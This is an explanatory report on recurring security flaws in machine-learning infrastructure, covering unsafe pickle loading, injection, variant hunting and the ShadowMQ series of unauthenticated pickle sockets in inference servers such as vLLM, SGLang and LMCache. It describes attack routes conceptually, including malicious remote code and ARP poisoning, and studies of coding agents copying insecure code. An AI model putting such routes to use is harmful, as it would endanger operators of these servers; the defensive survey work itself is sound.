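# Recurring security flaws in machine-learning infrastructure: unsafe loading, injection, and the use of known cases to find others

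## How machine-learning software loads files and messages from outside

AI infrastructure is the reusable software that developers use to train, serve and evaluate machine-learning models, fetch documents for them, and run agents on top of them. It excludes the models themselves, which are mostly very large files of numbers, and the finished applications that end users see. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, collected 688 such projects from the code-hosting site GitHub, just over half of them written mainly in Python. Many of these projects do similar work, and security researchers keep finding the same few flaws in them, even though different people wrote them. Typically, the software runs code that somebody put into a downloaded file, or executes a stranger's text as a command. When such a flaw becomes public in one project, the maintainers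 of similar projects have reason to check whether theirs has it too, which depends on what the software takes in from outside and what it does with that input.

### One ordinary job

Suppose a user wants a chatbot that answers questions the way her company's support desk does. She picks a published model, names it in a line of Python, adds a small file that adjusts its style, loads a dataset of support questions and runs the model on a machine with several graphics processors. Apart from her few lines of code, nearly everything in that job comes from other people.

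A user can download a model from a hub, a website where anyone with an account can publish models and datasets. The company Hugging Face runs the largest hub, which hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026 (Applegate and Kellas, *PICKLEFUZZER*, 2026). To load a model, the user calls `from_pretrained`, a function in Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library for running models. According to Hugging Face's guide *Loading models*, the function downloads a configuration, which is a short file of settings such as the number of layers and the vocabulary size, and the weights, which are the numbers that training produced. The library builds a model of the right shape, fills it with random numbers, and then overwrites them with the downloaded weights.

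A checkpoint is a saved set of a model's weights. One that comes straight from a training run may also contain the optimiser's state, so that training can resume from it. If the repository offers its weights in safetensors, a format for named arrays of numbers, the loading function uses that version. Older repositories may have only files in pickle, Python's own format for saving objects.

The library already contains the Python code that defines the layers of common model designs, but it may lack the code for a new design. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who invents a new way of encoding word positions. The weights are of little use without the code that applies them, and if the researcher does not publish that code, every user has to rewrite it. Some repositories therefore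 include Python files as well. If a user sets `trust_remote_code=True`, the library can download those files and run them with the same privileges as any other Python program the user starts.

Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories (1.74%), including those of prominent models such as DeepSeek-R1. Most of this code is there for good reason. But an attacker could deliver malicious code to users by publishing an altered copy of a good model, taking over a trusted publisher's account, or changing the files during download or in the cache on a user's disk. Hugging Face advises users to load one exact revision of a repository, which protects them against later changes to the code but doesn't help if that revision was already malicious.

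An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes the behaviour of a base model. Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format*, which describes the files that its adapter library writes, gives an example with a base model of about 420 megabytes and an adapter of about 260 kilobytes. An adapter consists of a configuration file and a weights file, which is either in safetensors or in an older format based on pickle. A small pickle file is as dangerous to load as a large one. The configuration usually contains the name or path of the base model. A tool that follows this entry fetches a second repository, chosen by the adapter's author.

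The dataset has its own loading function. Hugging Face's *Build and load* describes how it fetches the files, picks a reader by file extension, unpacks any compressed archives and builds a table on the user's disk. It then checks that the expected files have arrived, but by default it does not compare checksums, which would reveal altered contents. Datasets could once include their own Python script for preparing the data, and Hugging Face's *Create a dataset loading script* shows that users had to allow such scripts with the same `trust_remote_code` option. Version 4.0.0 of the library dropped these scripts, as a reply in the forum thread *Cannot load Conll2003* explains to a user whose dataset had stopped loading because it depended on one. Even a plain table contains text written by strangers, which becomes a security risk when another program copies a cell into a command.

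Finally, the software passes work between processes. A large model may not fit on one graphics processor, so serving software often starts several processes, for example one that receives requests and others that do the computing. One process cannot hand a Python object directly to another, so the sender turns the object into bytes and the receiver rebuilds it. Pickle is a convenient way to do both, and the documentation of Python's *pickle* module describes a feature for moving large blocks of data between processes with less copying. These messages are internal only as long as no outsider can reach the connection, though a programmer may well regard them as internal because they do not come from a hub.

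### Why loading a pickle can run code

Deserialisation means rebuilding objects from bytes. Pickle can save and rebuild nearly any kind of Python object, which largely explains its popularity. It does this by storing instructions that specify which function or class to call, and with which arguments, to make the object again.

When another program loads the file, a small interpreter inside Python runs the instructions in order, with no branches. It keeps intermediate results on a stack, a pile where it mostly adds and removes things at the top. Some instructions put a number or a piece of text on the stack. Others import a function or class by name and put that on the stack, or call a function with arguments from the stack. At the end, the program receives the object on top. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a saved object whose instructions refer to a library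 function that reads weights from a file. Loading the object calls that function, as the programmer intended.

A pickle contains the names of functions but not their code, and Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* points out that this does little to restrict an attacker. Python comes with functions that start other programs and functions that execute text as Python code. By default, the loader imports any name it finds in the data, and whoever wrote the data chose both the name and the arguments. Anyone who can supply the file can therefore run code on the machine that loads it. If that person is an outsider, this is remote code execution, which is usually one of the worst things that can happen to a server.

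Pickle is designed so that loading a file can run code, which means an attacker doesn't need to find a bug in it. Inspecting the loaded object doesn't prevent the attack, because the code runs before loading finishes. The official Python documentation prominently warns, "Only unpickle data you trust."

There are partial remedies. A program can restrict the names the loader accepts, and PyTorch, the main framework for developing models, now does so by default when it loads checkpoints. A publisher can sign a file, which lets users confirm where it came from but does not show that it is harmless. Hugging Face scans the pickles on its hub without running them and displays the names they import, but it warns users that the method is not foolproof.

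Some file formats hold only data. A JSON file, for example, can contain numbers, text, lists and labelled fields, which the loading program copies into memory. Nothing in the format tells the program to call a function. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) divides model formats into code-based ones such as pickle and data-based ones such as JSON. It also distinguishes files that hold everything needed to restore a model from those that hold only a part, such as the weights.

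It is hard to make a model file both safe and complete. A file that contains only weights is useful only to a program that already knows how the layers fit together, and for a new design that program may well come from the same repository as the weights. The software that reads a data-based format can also have flaws of its own, and Digregorio and colleagues found several. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found that about 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month still contained pickle files, often next to a safetensors copy of the same weights.

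### Injection

In an injection flaw, an interpreter treats data as a command, a query or a template. The program combines fixed text written by the programmer with text from outside and passes the result to the interpreter. This may be the operating system's command line, a database, or a template engine, which fills in the blanks of a page or a prompt and can often evaluate small expressions. Nothing in the combined text marks which characters came from outside. If the outside text contains characters with a special meaning in the interpreter's language, it can end the value the programmer intended and begin a new instruction.

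The usual fix for injection is to send the query and the value to the database separately. If an interpreter doesn't allow this, the program can reject any value that is not on a list of expected ones. Pickle needs a different fix because the entire file is a program, with no fixed part to protect from inserted values.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) uses the term prompt injection for cases where a model or application treats an attacker's content as instructions. Here the interpreter is a language model. Injection into command lines, databases and template engines is much older and doesn't require a model, but the two can occur together, for instance when a language model turns a user's question into a database query.

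### Source, sink, guard and trust boundary

A library might print a name label for each new reader. The reader types a name into a web form, and the library's program sends it to a label printer. The printer reproduces ordinary text but treats any line that starts with an asterisk as a setting, such as the number of copies. If nobody at the library has thought about this, someone can enter an asterisk and the number fifty, and the printer will produce fifty blank labels.

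The web form is the source, the point where outside data enters. The sink is the dangerous operation that the data reaches, here the part of the printer that applies settings. The program lacked a guard between them, a check that rejects names starting with an asterisk. A check for empty names would not count as a guard, because it would let those names through. A proper check in the web form would still miss names that staff import from a spreadsheet. The trust boundary separates the public, whose input the library should not rely on, from the library's staff and equipment. If only librarians could fill in the form, the same flaw would be a nuisance at most, since they can already print fifty labels whenever they like.

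In the chatbot job, the source might be a web page field where a user types an adapter's location, or a network port that accepts messages. The sink might be a pickle loader or a command line. A flaw's trigger semantics are the conditions that must hold for someone to exploit it: who controls the input, how it travels, which operation it reaches and which guard is missing.

### Public records, reference vulnerabilities and variants

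Most flaws that become public receive a shared identifier called a CVE. CVE-2025-53002, for example, identifies a flaw in how the training framework LLaMA-Factory loaded adapters. An advisory is a notice in which the maintainers or a database operator describe the flaw, the affected versions and any fix. GitHub gives its advisories separate identifiers that begin with GHSA. Many advisories include a severity score, usually on the 0-to-10 CVSS scale. Whoever assigns the score answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether an attack works over a network, whether it requires an account and how much damage it would do. The basic score does not measure how likely an attack is.

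The same flaw often appears in several databases, so counting records can greatly overstate the number of flaws. Dong and colleagues kept 597 records on AI infrastructure in their main dataset, but these describe only 251 different vulnerabilities, in 18 projects. For 232 of the vulnerabilities, public material explained how an attacker triggers the flaw. A search for similar flaws needs that explanation, and an identifier and severity score alone would be of little help.

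A reference vulnerability is a disclosed flaw used as the starting point for such a search. A variant is a flaw with the same cause and trigger in other code, whether somebody copied that code or wrote it independently. Suppose the next town's library bought its software from a different company. Readers register at a kiosk, which saves their names to a file, and every night a second program sends the file to the same model of printer. The two libraries' programs may share no code, but the asterisk works in both, so the second flaw is a variant of the first. A third library's program also mishandles names from the public, but it crashes on names of more than forty letters, which is a different flaw.

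Dong and colleagues define a variant roughly as a flaw whose source and sink are of the same types as in the reference vulnerability, and whose path between them preserves the trigger semantics. The implementation details may differ. This definition is much narrower than a category such as "injection" but much wider than identical code. Applying it requires judgement, because someone has to decide which differences are details. Variants can also occur in the same project as the reference vulnerability. For example, they report more than 17 variants of one database injection flaw in different modules of `llama_index`, a framework for building agents.

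## Why the same flaw appears in separate projects

The same flaw can get into two projects in three ways. Someone may copy code from one to the other, both may use a component that is easy to misuse, or two teams may independently make the same mistake when building the same feature. The best way to search for further cases depends on which of these happened. Searching for matching text finds copies. Dependency lists, which name the libraries a project needs, show which projects use a risky component. If the teams worked independently, the searcher has to understand what each program does, which takes far more work.

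Copying often leaves direct evidence. A comment or copyright notice at the top of a file may name the project it came from, and the version history shows which project had the code first. If the flaw comes from a shared component, both projects call the same function in the same library, while the code around the call differs. Independent work is harder to prove because the main evidence is that two programs do similar things and nobody can find a connection. Even then, a developer could have read the other project's code and written something similar from memory.

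The same flaw can also appear in separate projects for more than one reason. ShadowMQ, a group of flaws in servers that run models, spread when developers copied code from one server to another, and the copied code was dangerous because it used pickle.

### Copied code

The best-documented cases of copying come from web programming. In *Leveraging Flawed Tutorials for Seeding Large-Scale Web Vulnerability Discovery* (2017), Unruh, Shastry and colleagues ran six Google searches for programming help and read the first five results of each. Nine of these 30 tutorials contained a security flaw, usually database injection. They turned the flawed snippets into patterns that ignored variable names but kept the order of operations, then searched for these patterns in 64,415 GitHub projects written in PHP, a language for building websites.

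A search for code resembling flawed tutorial snippets found 820 matches, and manual review confirmed that 117 of them were vulnerable. Only eight of the 117 were copies of a tutorial, all of the same one. The other 109 had the same structure as a flawed snippet, but many people may have written PHP database queries that way at the time. The count of eight is probably too low, because the search missed any copy in which the developer had added a line in the middle. Still, the gap between eight and 117 is a good reason not to infer copying from resemblance.

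Akhoundali, Rietveld and colleagues (2025), in *Eradicating the Unseen*, traced a single code snippet through 15 years. The snippet creates a small file server in JavaScript, and its flaw lets visitors read files outside the public folder. The oldest version they found was posted in 2010 on GitHub's site for sharing snippets. A commenter warned about the flaw in 2012, but others tested the code and declared it safe, probably because they used a browser, which removes the malicious part of an address before sending it. An attacker can send the address without a browser. By 2015 the snippet had reached the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, on a page that has since had more than 758,000 views. Several programming courses also taught it.

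Akhoundali and colleagues confirmed the flaw in 1,756 projects by attacking local copies. Only 14% of the projects they notified fixed it. The researchers did not establish where each project got its code, but the snippet's spread from site to site is well documented, and it shows that a public warning achieves little if nobody demonstrates the attack.

There is much less evidence of copying between machine-learning projects. *Unraveling Code Clone Dynamics in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Assi, Hassan and Zou, 2024) compared the Python files of nine frameworks, including TensorFlow, PyTorch and Ray, at 28 quarterly intervals, and counted two files as clones if they were at least 60% similar. Many clones came from Keras, whose code became part of TensorFlow. Apart from these, the study found only 20 pairs, 13 of which contained probability functions or standard model designs. One pair, in Aesara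 and BentoML, dealt with turning Python objects into bytes, the kind of operation behind the pickle flaws. One file in Ray came from a TensorFlow tutorial.

Twenty pairs is very few for projects of this size. But Assi and colleagues compared whole files, which could miss a copied unsafe function, since such a function may be only a few lines long. They did not look for security flaws, and their data predate most of the AI infrastructure now on GitHub. They also found that clones gradually disappear as each project rewrites or drops its version. The pair in Aesara and BentoML lasted a single quarter. Two projects can therefore have inherited a flaw from the same file even though their current code looks quite different, and only the version history would show the shared origin.

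### Shared components

If a library has an ordinary bug, its maintainers fix it once and everyone else installs the new version. A component that is easy to misuse is harder to deal with, because it works as intended and each project has to correct its own code. Pickle is the obvious example. Another is Hydra, a library for managing a program's settings, which can call functions named in a configuration file.

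Machine-learning software shares a lot of components. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,859 applications on Hugging Face. These listed 6,089 library versions as direct requirements, which in turn needed another 2,773. Public databases contained 1,229 vulnerabilities in these libraries. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) found that machine-learning packages account for 91.1% of the reported vulnerabilities in the packages it analysed.

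These figures mostly cover bugs inside libraries, and a project's unsafe use of pickle would not appear in them as a flaw in pickle. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) comes closer to measuring misuse because it draws on what developers of AI projects report on GitHub and Hugging Face. Unsafe deserialisation and incompatible dependencies were among the security problems they reported most often.

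A shared component can also remove a flaw from many projects at once. Only two of the 117 vulnerable matches in the tutorial study were in the 6,314 most popular projects. Unruh and colleagues attribute this to these projects' wide use of newer database libraries, which prevent the classic form of injection. PyTorch's safer default for loading checkpoints should have a similar effect in projects that don't turn it off.

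### Many teams building the same thing

Independent repetition of a flaw is plausible only if many teams build similar software. Dong and colleagues collected 688 repositories mainly to measure whether they do. Of these, 676 date from 2023 or later: 124 from 2023, 142 from 2024, 262 from 2025 and 148 from the first three months of 2026. More than half of the 688 (373) are frameworks for running agents. The growth may look steeper than it was because the search excluded archived repositories, and older projects have had more time to be archived.

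Not all of these teams worked independently. Of the agent frameworks, 53 were created in February 2026, and 36 of those closely resembled OpenClaw, a popular earlier framework. The 73 repositories of all types created that month had 72 different owners. Dong and colleagues take the resemblance as a sign of reuse within the OpenClaw family, but they do not report how much code the projects share.

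They looked more closely at seven frameworks for training models: LLaMA-Factory, ms-swift, axolotl, TRL, verl, OpenRLHF and unsloth. They first compared the READMEs, the pages that introduce each repository. They used a language model to convert each README into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how similar the lists were to each other, with 1 meaning identical. The median score was 0.88, and the closest pair, verl and OpenRLHF, scored 0.94.

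The second comparison used 12 features, which the researchers identified from the names of files and folders. Five of these appeared in six of the seven frameworks:

- resuming training from a checkpoint
- splitting training across several processors
- support for vLLM, a widely used program for running models
- tests
- files that list dependencies or describe the software environment

This is weak evidence that the frameworks work alike. Nearly every serious Python project has tests and a list of dependencies. Support for vLLM suggests a shared component at least as much as a similar design. Any two pages about training language models will resemble each other, whatever the code behind them does. A score of 0.88 would mean more if the paper also gave the score for two unrelated Python projects. Dong and colleagues call the file-name features a "proxy", since a folder called "checkpoints"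 shows that a program saves its state, but not whether it loads that state safely.

LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift are better evidence than the averages that projects repeat this flaw independently. Both frameworks let a user choose an adapter through a web page. LLaMA-Factory passes the choice to its loading code through ordinary function calls, whereas ms-swift runs a command that starts a second program to do the loading. Dong and colleagues report the same unsafe loading in both. They found it in ms-swift with InfraScope, their system for finding variants, which started from the public LLaMA-Factory flaw. If the two teams made the mistake independently, we would expect to see it in the same feature but with a different path through the code, as we do here. However, nobody has checked the two projects' histories to rule out that one team borrowed the idea from the other.

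### Which flaws recur

Dong and colleagues also grouped the 232 vulnerabilities with a known trigger by the job the software was doing and the type of flaw. These were the strongest patterns across projects:

| Pattern | Vulnerabilities | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that exhaust a model server's resources | 16 | 4 |
| Ways around access controls | 13 | 4 |
| Server-side request forgery | 11 | 7 |
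| Unsafe deserialisation when loading a model | 9 | 5 |

In server-side request forgery, an attacker makes a server fetch an address that the attacker chooses, which may be inside a private network. Unsafe model loading is last in the table, although it is the flaw most particular to machine learning. The last column is a better measure of whether flaws recur across projects, and there request forgery ranks first and unsafe loading second. The 16 cases of resource exhaustion come from only four projects, so many of them must be repeats within the same project.

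Two flaws in the same row are not necessarily variants of each other. There are many ways to get around an access control, and a fix for one may be irrelevant to another. The four patterns cover only 49 of the 232 vulnerabilities. The whole dataset comes from 18 projects, so we can't infer much from it about the hundreds of others in the collection. Some of those may be safer, but for many of them, probably either nobody has looked for flaws or nobody has published what they found.

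The ranking depends heavily on how researchers choose and group their cases. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, studied 295 GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mention language-model software. Code injection was the most common label, with 24 cases, and deserialisation tied for second with one type of command injection, at 22 each. The deserialisation count includes cases anywhere in a program, whereas the nine cases in the table involve only model loading. Resource exhaustion looks less common partly because it is split among several labels. Three of them add up to 37 mentions, though one advisory can carry more than one label.

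### Is AI infrastructure different from other software?

The measurement by Dong and colleagues has no comparison group. If a similar study of web shops or accounting programs found just as much repetition, the repetition would not need an explanation specific to AI infrastructure.

*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) separates two groups of vulnerabilities in the same kind of software: 41 that an attacker can exploit only if a language model is involved, and 75 that need no model. The 75 largely resembled flaws in conventional software, and many involved unsafe file access, injection into web pages or resource exhaustion. Injection and code execution made up 65.9% of the 41. The paper also reports that only 11 of the 1,229 library vulnerabilities from the earlier study of Hugging Face applications require a language model.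 Shifat and colleagues likewise found no new class of coding weakness in the advisories they studied.

Most of these flaws are of old types, but AI infrastructure could still have more of them than older software. In *Machine Learning Bug Bonanza*, the software security company JFrog compares mlflow, which tracks machine-learning experiments and models, with Jenkins, an older program for building and testing software. Over two years, mlflow had 15 critical CVEs and Jenkins had two. JFrog attributes such differences to the immaturity of the field.

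That may well be right, since there has been less time to find a young project's mistakes. But the number of published flaws also depends on how hard people look. JFrog's own team was searching machine-learning projects at the time, and disclosed 22 vulnerabilities in 15 of them. The bounty platform huntr, from which Ma, Rong and colleagues drew their list of projects, pays specifically for flaws in AI software. A fair comparison would divide the number of flaws by the effort put into finding them. JFrog's comparison does not do this, and it covers only two programs.

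### Code written by language models

Developers now leave much of their programming to coding agents, language models that can read a repository, edit its files and run its tests. An agent may repeat a flaw from the surrounding code. It may also give the same flawed solution to two teams that have never seen each other's work.

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested how surrounding code affects the code that agents write. The researchers removed security-critical code from real C and C++ projects and asked agents to write it again. In one version of each project, similar code elsewhere mostly included the necessary safety check, and in the other it mostly did not. The researchers then built the program and tried an input known to trigger the original flaw.

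All five agents produced secure solutions less often with the unsafe examples. The share of secure solutions fell by an average of 35.4 percentage points, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it fell from 91% to 42%. When the researchers asked the agents to review their flawed code, the agents identified the vulnerability 69.9% of the time. When asked instead to explain their choice, in 76.5% of cases they pointed to similar code elsewhere.

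The effect was much smaller when agents wrote a new web application in a repository that already held unrelated ones. Compared with having no existing applications, flawed ones lowered the share of new applications that were correct and secure by 3.4 percentage points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. Telling agents to follow the existing style strengthened both effects. Warning them not to copy bugs from existing code helped some agents but also made them benefit less from good examples.

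The experiments tested copying within one repository, and none of their tasks involved machine-learning frameworks. They suggest how a flaw could spread across the modules of a single project. To carry the flaw into another project this way, the agent would have to see the flawed code while working on that project, for example because a developer asks it to imitate a competitor's feature.

An earlier experiment found no such effect. *SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI coding tools, showed models either the flawed or the repaired version of each of 200 vulnerable functions. The models reproduced flaws no less often after seeing the repaired version. The two results may be compatible, because an isolated example is easy to ignore, whereas the agents in the C and C++ tasks had to work with the surrounding code. The newer study also used more recent models.

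There is more evidence that models repeat the same flaws when they write code from scratch. Akhoundali and colleagues asked several chatbots for a simple file server, and 76 of 80 answers contained the flaw from the 2010 snippet. When they asked for a secure server from the start, 56 of 80 answers still did. Those chatbots are now old, and some ran on GPT-3.5. But Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, found a similar overlap between newer products. They gave ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini identical requests for automation scripts. Nine of the 17 types of flaw they identified appeared in the code from all three. Claude Code, another AI tool, reviewed the scripts for security flaws, so the exact count depends on its judgement.

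*Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,050 programs generated by six models. A model tended to repeat the same flaws in a given feature, such as a login page, even when the researchers reworded the request or asked for a different kind of application. Automatic scanners identified the flaws. Scanners raise some false alarms, but these probably don't explain the whole pattern.

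Code-generating models blur the line between copying and independent work. Two teams may get much the same code from the same model, even if their projects share no files or history and neither team knows of the other. Someone who later compares the projects would probably conclude that the teams made the same mistake independently.

It is unclear how many flaws have arisen this way. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) attributes more than 75% of its sampled vulnerabilities to people. AI's share is larger in C# and PHP, which the paper connects with repetitive code. People may also have written most of the code in the sample, so these figures don't show that AI writes safer code. The share of code written by AI has probably grown since then. Sun and colleagues cite a report from Google that agents generate 75% of its new code.

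## Pickle messages between the processes of an inference server

ShadowMQ, the group of flaws that spread partly through copied code, affects inference servers, which run a trained model and answer requests. In these flaws, a process unpickles messages from a network connection without checking who sent them. By October 2026, researchers had found this basic mistake in at least 11 inference servers and supporting libraries.

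### Why the processes exchange Python objects

A model too large for one graphics processor usually runs as several processes, and the largest models need several machines. Some servers also divide the work by stage. In disaggregated serving, for example, one group of machines handles the prompt and sends its intermediate results to another group, which generates the answer. The program LMCache stores such results so that several processes can reuse them instead of recomputing them.

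The processes of an inference server constantly exchange messages. A message about a new request might be a Python object containing the user's text, an image and a dozen settings. With pickle, a developer can send this object using one call on each side. With JSON, the developer has to write code to convert the object into plain text and numbers, code to rebuild it at the other end, and more code whenever someone adds a field.

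ZeroMQ, a widely used messaging library, makes this even easier. Its Python version has a function, `recv_pyobj()`, that waits for a message and returns a Python object. Oligo Security, which discovered ShadowMQ, shows that the function passes the received bytes straight to pickle. The name doesn't indicate this, and Oligo complains that documentation rarely warns developers about it.

An outsider can exploit this only if they can send a message to the program's socket (its end of a network connection) without authenticating, and the program unpickles what it receives. If only processes on the same machine can reach the socket, an attacker must already have access to that machine.

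The address a program listens on largely determines whether outsiders can reach its socket. A program listening on localhost, a machine's address for itself, accepts only local connections, which is enough for a server on one machine. A server spread over several machines has to listen on the network, and several of the projects below listened on every network interface the machine had, including any exposed to the internet.

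### The ShadowMQ disclosures

In 2024, Oligo's researchers noticed that Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building applications on language models, called `recv_pyobj()` on a network socket that required no authentication. Meta replaced pickle with a JSON-based format that October, and the flaw was recorded as CVE-2024-50050. Oligo then examined other inference servers and found the same pattern in five of them.

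CVE-2025-30165, disclosed in May 2025, is a flaw in the vLLM code that passes messages between machines. An attacker could exploit it by ARP cache poisoning, which tricks computers on a local network into sending their traffic to the wrong machine, according to the advisory text in OSV (2026), a public database of flaws in open-source software. The victim's own connection then leads to the attacker, so the attacker doesn't have to connect to the victim.

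Oligo lists the vLLM flaw as fixed because vLLM now uses a newer engine, V1, by default. The Hacker News, a security news site, calls it unfixed, which seems more accurate because the maintainers did not repair the old engine, V0. The new default protects users who accept it, but anyone who chose to run V0 remained vulnerable.

Other advisories show that vLLM's problem was wider than Oligo's timeline suggests. CERT.dk's *ghsa-5vqr-wprc-cpp7* (2025) reproduces a report, published by GitHub in March 2025, two months before Oligo's disclosure, that vLLM's `MessageQueue` class unpickled whatever it received. OSV's *GHSA-x3m8-f7g5-qhm7* (2025), a critical advisory from the same month, covers vLLM's integration with Mooncake, a system for moving cached data between machines. This second flaw affected only deployments that used Mooncake.

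In April, russellb (2025) published a second advisory about the integration, *Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration*, on vLLM's GitHub page. The program used `recv_pyobj()` even to receive an acknowledgement, and its sockets listened on every network interface. Version 0.8.5 fixed the flaw.

In May 2025, NVIDIA fixed TensorRT-LLM, its software for running language models (CVE-2025-23254), by having the receiver verify each message with a secret key. In June, Modular fixed Max Server (CVE-2025-60455) by replacing pickle with msgpack, a compact binary format for much the same kinds of data as JSON. When Oligo published its account later that year, Microsoft's research framework Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable. The maintainers of SGLang, another popular inference server, had acknowledged the flaw, but their fixes were incomplete.

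### How much of ShadowMQ was copied

The best evidence of copying is the comment "Adapted from vLLM" at the top of SGLang's vulnerable file. Oligo also reports that Modular took logic for Max Server from both vLLM and SGLang, which connects three of the six projects.

Oligo gives no comparable evidence for Llama Stack, TensorRT-LLM or Sarathi-Serve. It found the Llama Stack flaw first but does not report that anybody copied Meta's code, although The Hacker News calls that flaw the root cause of the others. All six projects combined ZeroMQ with pickle, and a developer who combines them can easily introduce this flaw without having seen anyone else's version. Oligo's conclusion that the whole chain arose because one project copied another therefore goes further than its evidence.

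The number of servers at risk is also uncertain. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets on the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers. But ZeroMQ has many uses outside machine learning, and an open socket is dangerous in this way only if the program behind it unpickles messages.

### The same flaw in 2026

One might expect the publicity to have ended the matter. Instead, researchers disclosed further cases throughout 2026, mostly in projects that were not part of ShadowMQ:

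| Project | Made public in 2026 | Component | Likely route | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang | 12 March | Multimodal generation, separate encoder, crash-replay script | Repeated within the project | Version 0.5.10 |
| KTransformers | April | Scheduler | Unknown | None confirmed by 8 June |
| AITER | 1 June | Message queue between workers | Very probably copied from vLLM | Patch written, release expected as 0.1.15 |
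| SGLang | 16 July | Expert-parallel backup | Repeated within the project | None listed |
| LMDeploy | 19 August | Disaggregated serving | Shared ZeroMQ function | Version 0.16.0 |
| LightLLM | 14 September | Configuration server | Repeated within the project | None listed |
| LMCache | 7 October | Shared cache server | Shared use of pickle, inside msgpack | Version 0.5.6 |

**AITER** is a library that speeds up models on AMD's graphics processors. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, places AITER's flaw in the `MessageQueue` class in `shm_broadcast.py` and mentions a field that contains the address from which remote workers receive messages. vLLM's documentation lists a file, a class and a field with the same names. Two teams are unlikely to choose all three names independently, so somebody very probably copied the file. vLLM is the likelier origin, since its version of the class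 already had a public advisory in March 2025. A comment in AITER's file or an entry in its version history could settle the question, but the public vulnerability records do not mention either.

If AITER's developers did copy the file, their copy stayed vulnerable after vLLM responded to the original flaw, because changing vLLM's default engine does not fix code that another project has already copied. AITER's flaw became public about a year after Oligo's disclosure.

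The flaw also reached customers who may never have heard of AITER. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-49121*, the company includes the library in its vLLM packages for AMD hardware, which come with AI Inference Server and OpenShift AI. NVD also lists Red Hat Enterprise Linux AI as affected. Red Hat's packages contain AITER versions from 0.1.5 to 0.1.10.post2, all of which have the flaw. MITRE, which maintains the CVE list, links to a proposed code change as the patch. For the fix to reach customers, AITER's maintainers have to release the change, Red Hat has to build new packages, and customers have to install them.

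Red Hat gives the flaw a severity score of 8.1, while NVD gives it 9.8. The assessments differ only on how complex the attack is. Red Hat considers it complex because the attacker needs either access to the cluster's internal network or a way to give a worker a false address for its messages.

**LMDeploy** had a similar weakness in its outgoing connections. It loaded messages with `recv_pyobj()` and then checked that the result was an object of the expected type, but pickle runs code while it loads, so the check came too late. Lutra Security's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* (2026) adds that an attacker did not need to reach the ZeroMQ socket. A web request could set which machine the server received messages from, and by default the server accepted such requests without a key. The flaw did not affect servers that did not use disaggregated serving.

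There is no sign that LMDeploy's developers copied this code from a ShadowMQ project. They used the same convenience function, which is enough to explain the similarity. According to The Hacker News, the Python version of ZeroMQ has also addressed the issue, but the function still unpickled messages in LMDeploy in August 2026.

**SGLang** had already been part of ShadowMQ, so its maintainers knew about the danger. On 4 February 2026, a researcher at Orca Security reported the flaw in two more components, one for multimodal generation, which can produce images, and one that runs the encoder separately. The generation component was added to SGLang in November 2025, six months after Oligo disclosed the vLLM flaw. It listened on every network interface because its code ignored SGLang's address setting. Orca counted more than 20 uses of pickle's loading function in SGLang, so developers writing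 a new component had many examples to copy.

Orca and CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, contacted SGLang's maintainers several times but received no reply. CERT/CC published the flaws on 12 March as CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060, and by 7 April it listed version 0.5.10 as the fix. Both components are optional, and a server that only generates text does not normally run them. Orca knew of no attacks at the time. A third flaw, CVE-2026-3989, is in a script that replays saved crash data. It is triggered when an operator opens a malicious file, not when the server receives a network message.

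In July, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, described the same combination of an open socket and pickle in another optional part of SGLang and listed no fixed version. Repairing one component at a time has not been enough to rid the project of this flaw.

The flaw doesn't depend on ZeroMQ. **LightLLM**'s processes exchange some messages over WebSockets, a type of web connection designed for continuous communication. In March 2026, lucrbvi (2026) proposed replacing pickle with JSON on these connections to fix CVE-2026-26220. Six months later, *CVE-2026-90919* (2026), a listing by the security company OffSeq, reported a WebSocket connection in LightLLM that still unpickled messages from anyone. It lists every version up to 1.2.0 as affected.

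According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-26210*, **KTransformers** versions up to 0.5.3 unpickle messages from a socket that is open to every network interface when the server runs in one mode. Too little is public to say whether the flawed code was copied or written independently.

**LMCache** had no fix when JFrog disclosed its flaw on 7 October, as The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported that day. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), which draws on an advisory of 16 October, lists version 0.5.6 as fixed and all earlier versions from 0.3.9 onward as vulnerable. The release candidates (test versions) of 0.5.6 still contain the flaw, so operators who installed one need to upgrade again.

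### What each repair leaves open

The projects fixed what looks like the same flaw in different ways. Some stopped using pickle, while others kept it and tried to control who could send messages.

**JSON** eliminates the code execution that pickle allows, provided that no other part of the program unpickles the same data. Meta chose it for Llama Stack. LMDeploy's developers combined it with a check that each message has the expected structure, according to HOL's *CVE-2026-76850*. With JSON, developers have to write and maintain conversion code that pickle makes unnecessary.

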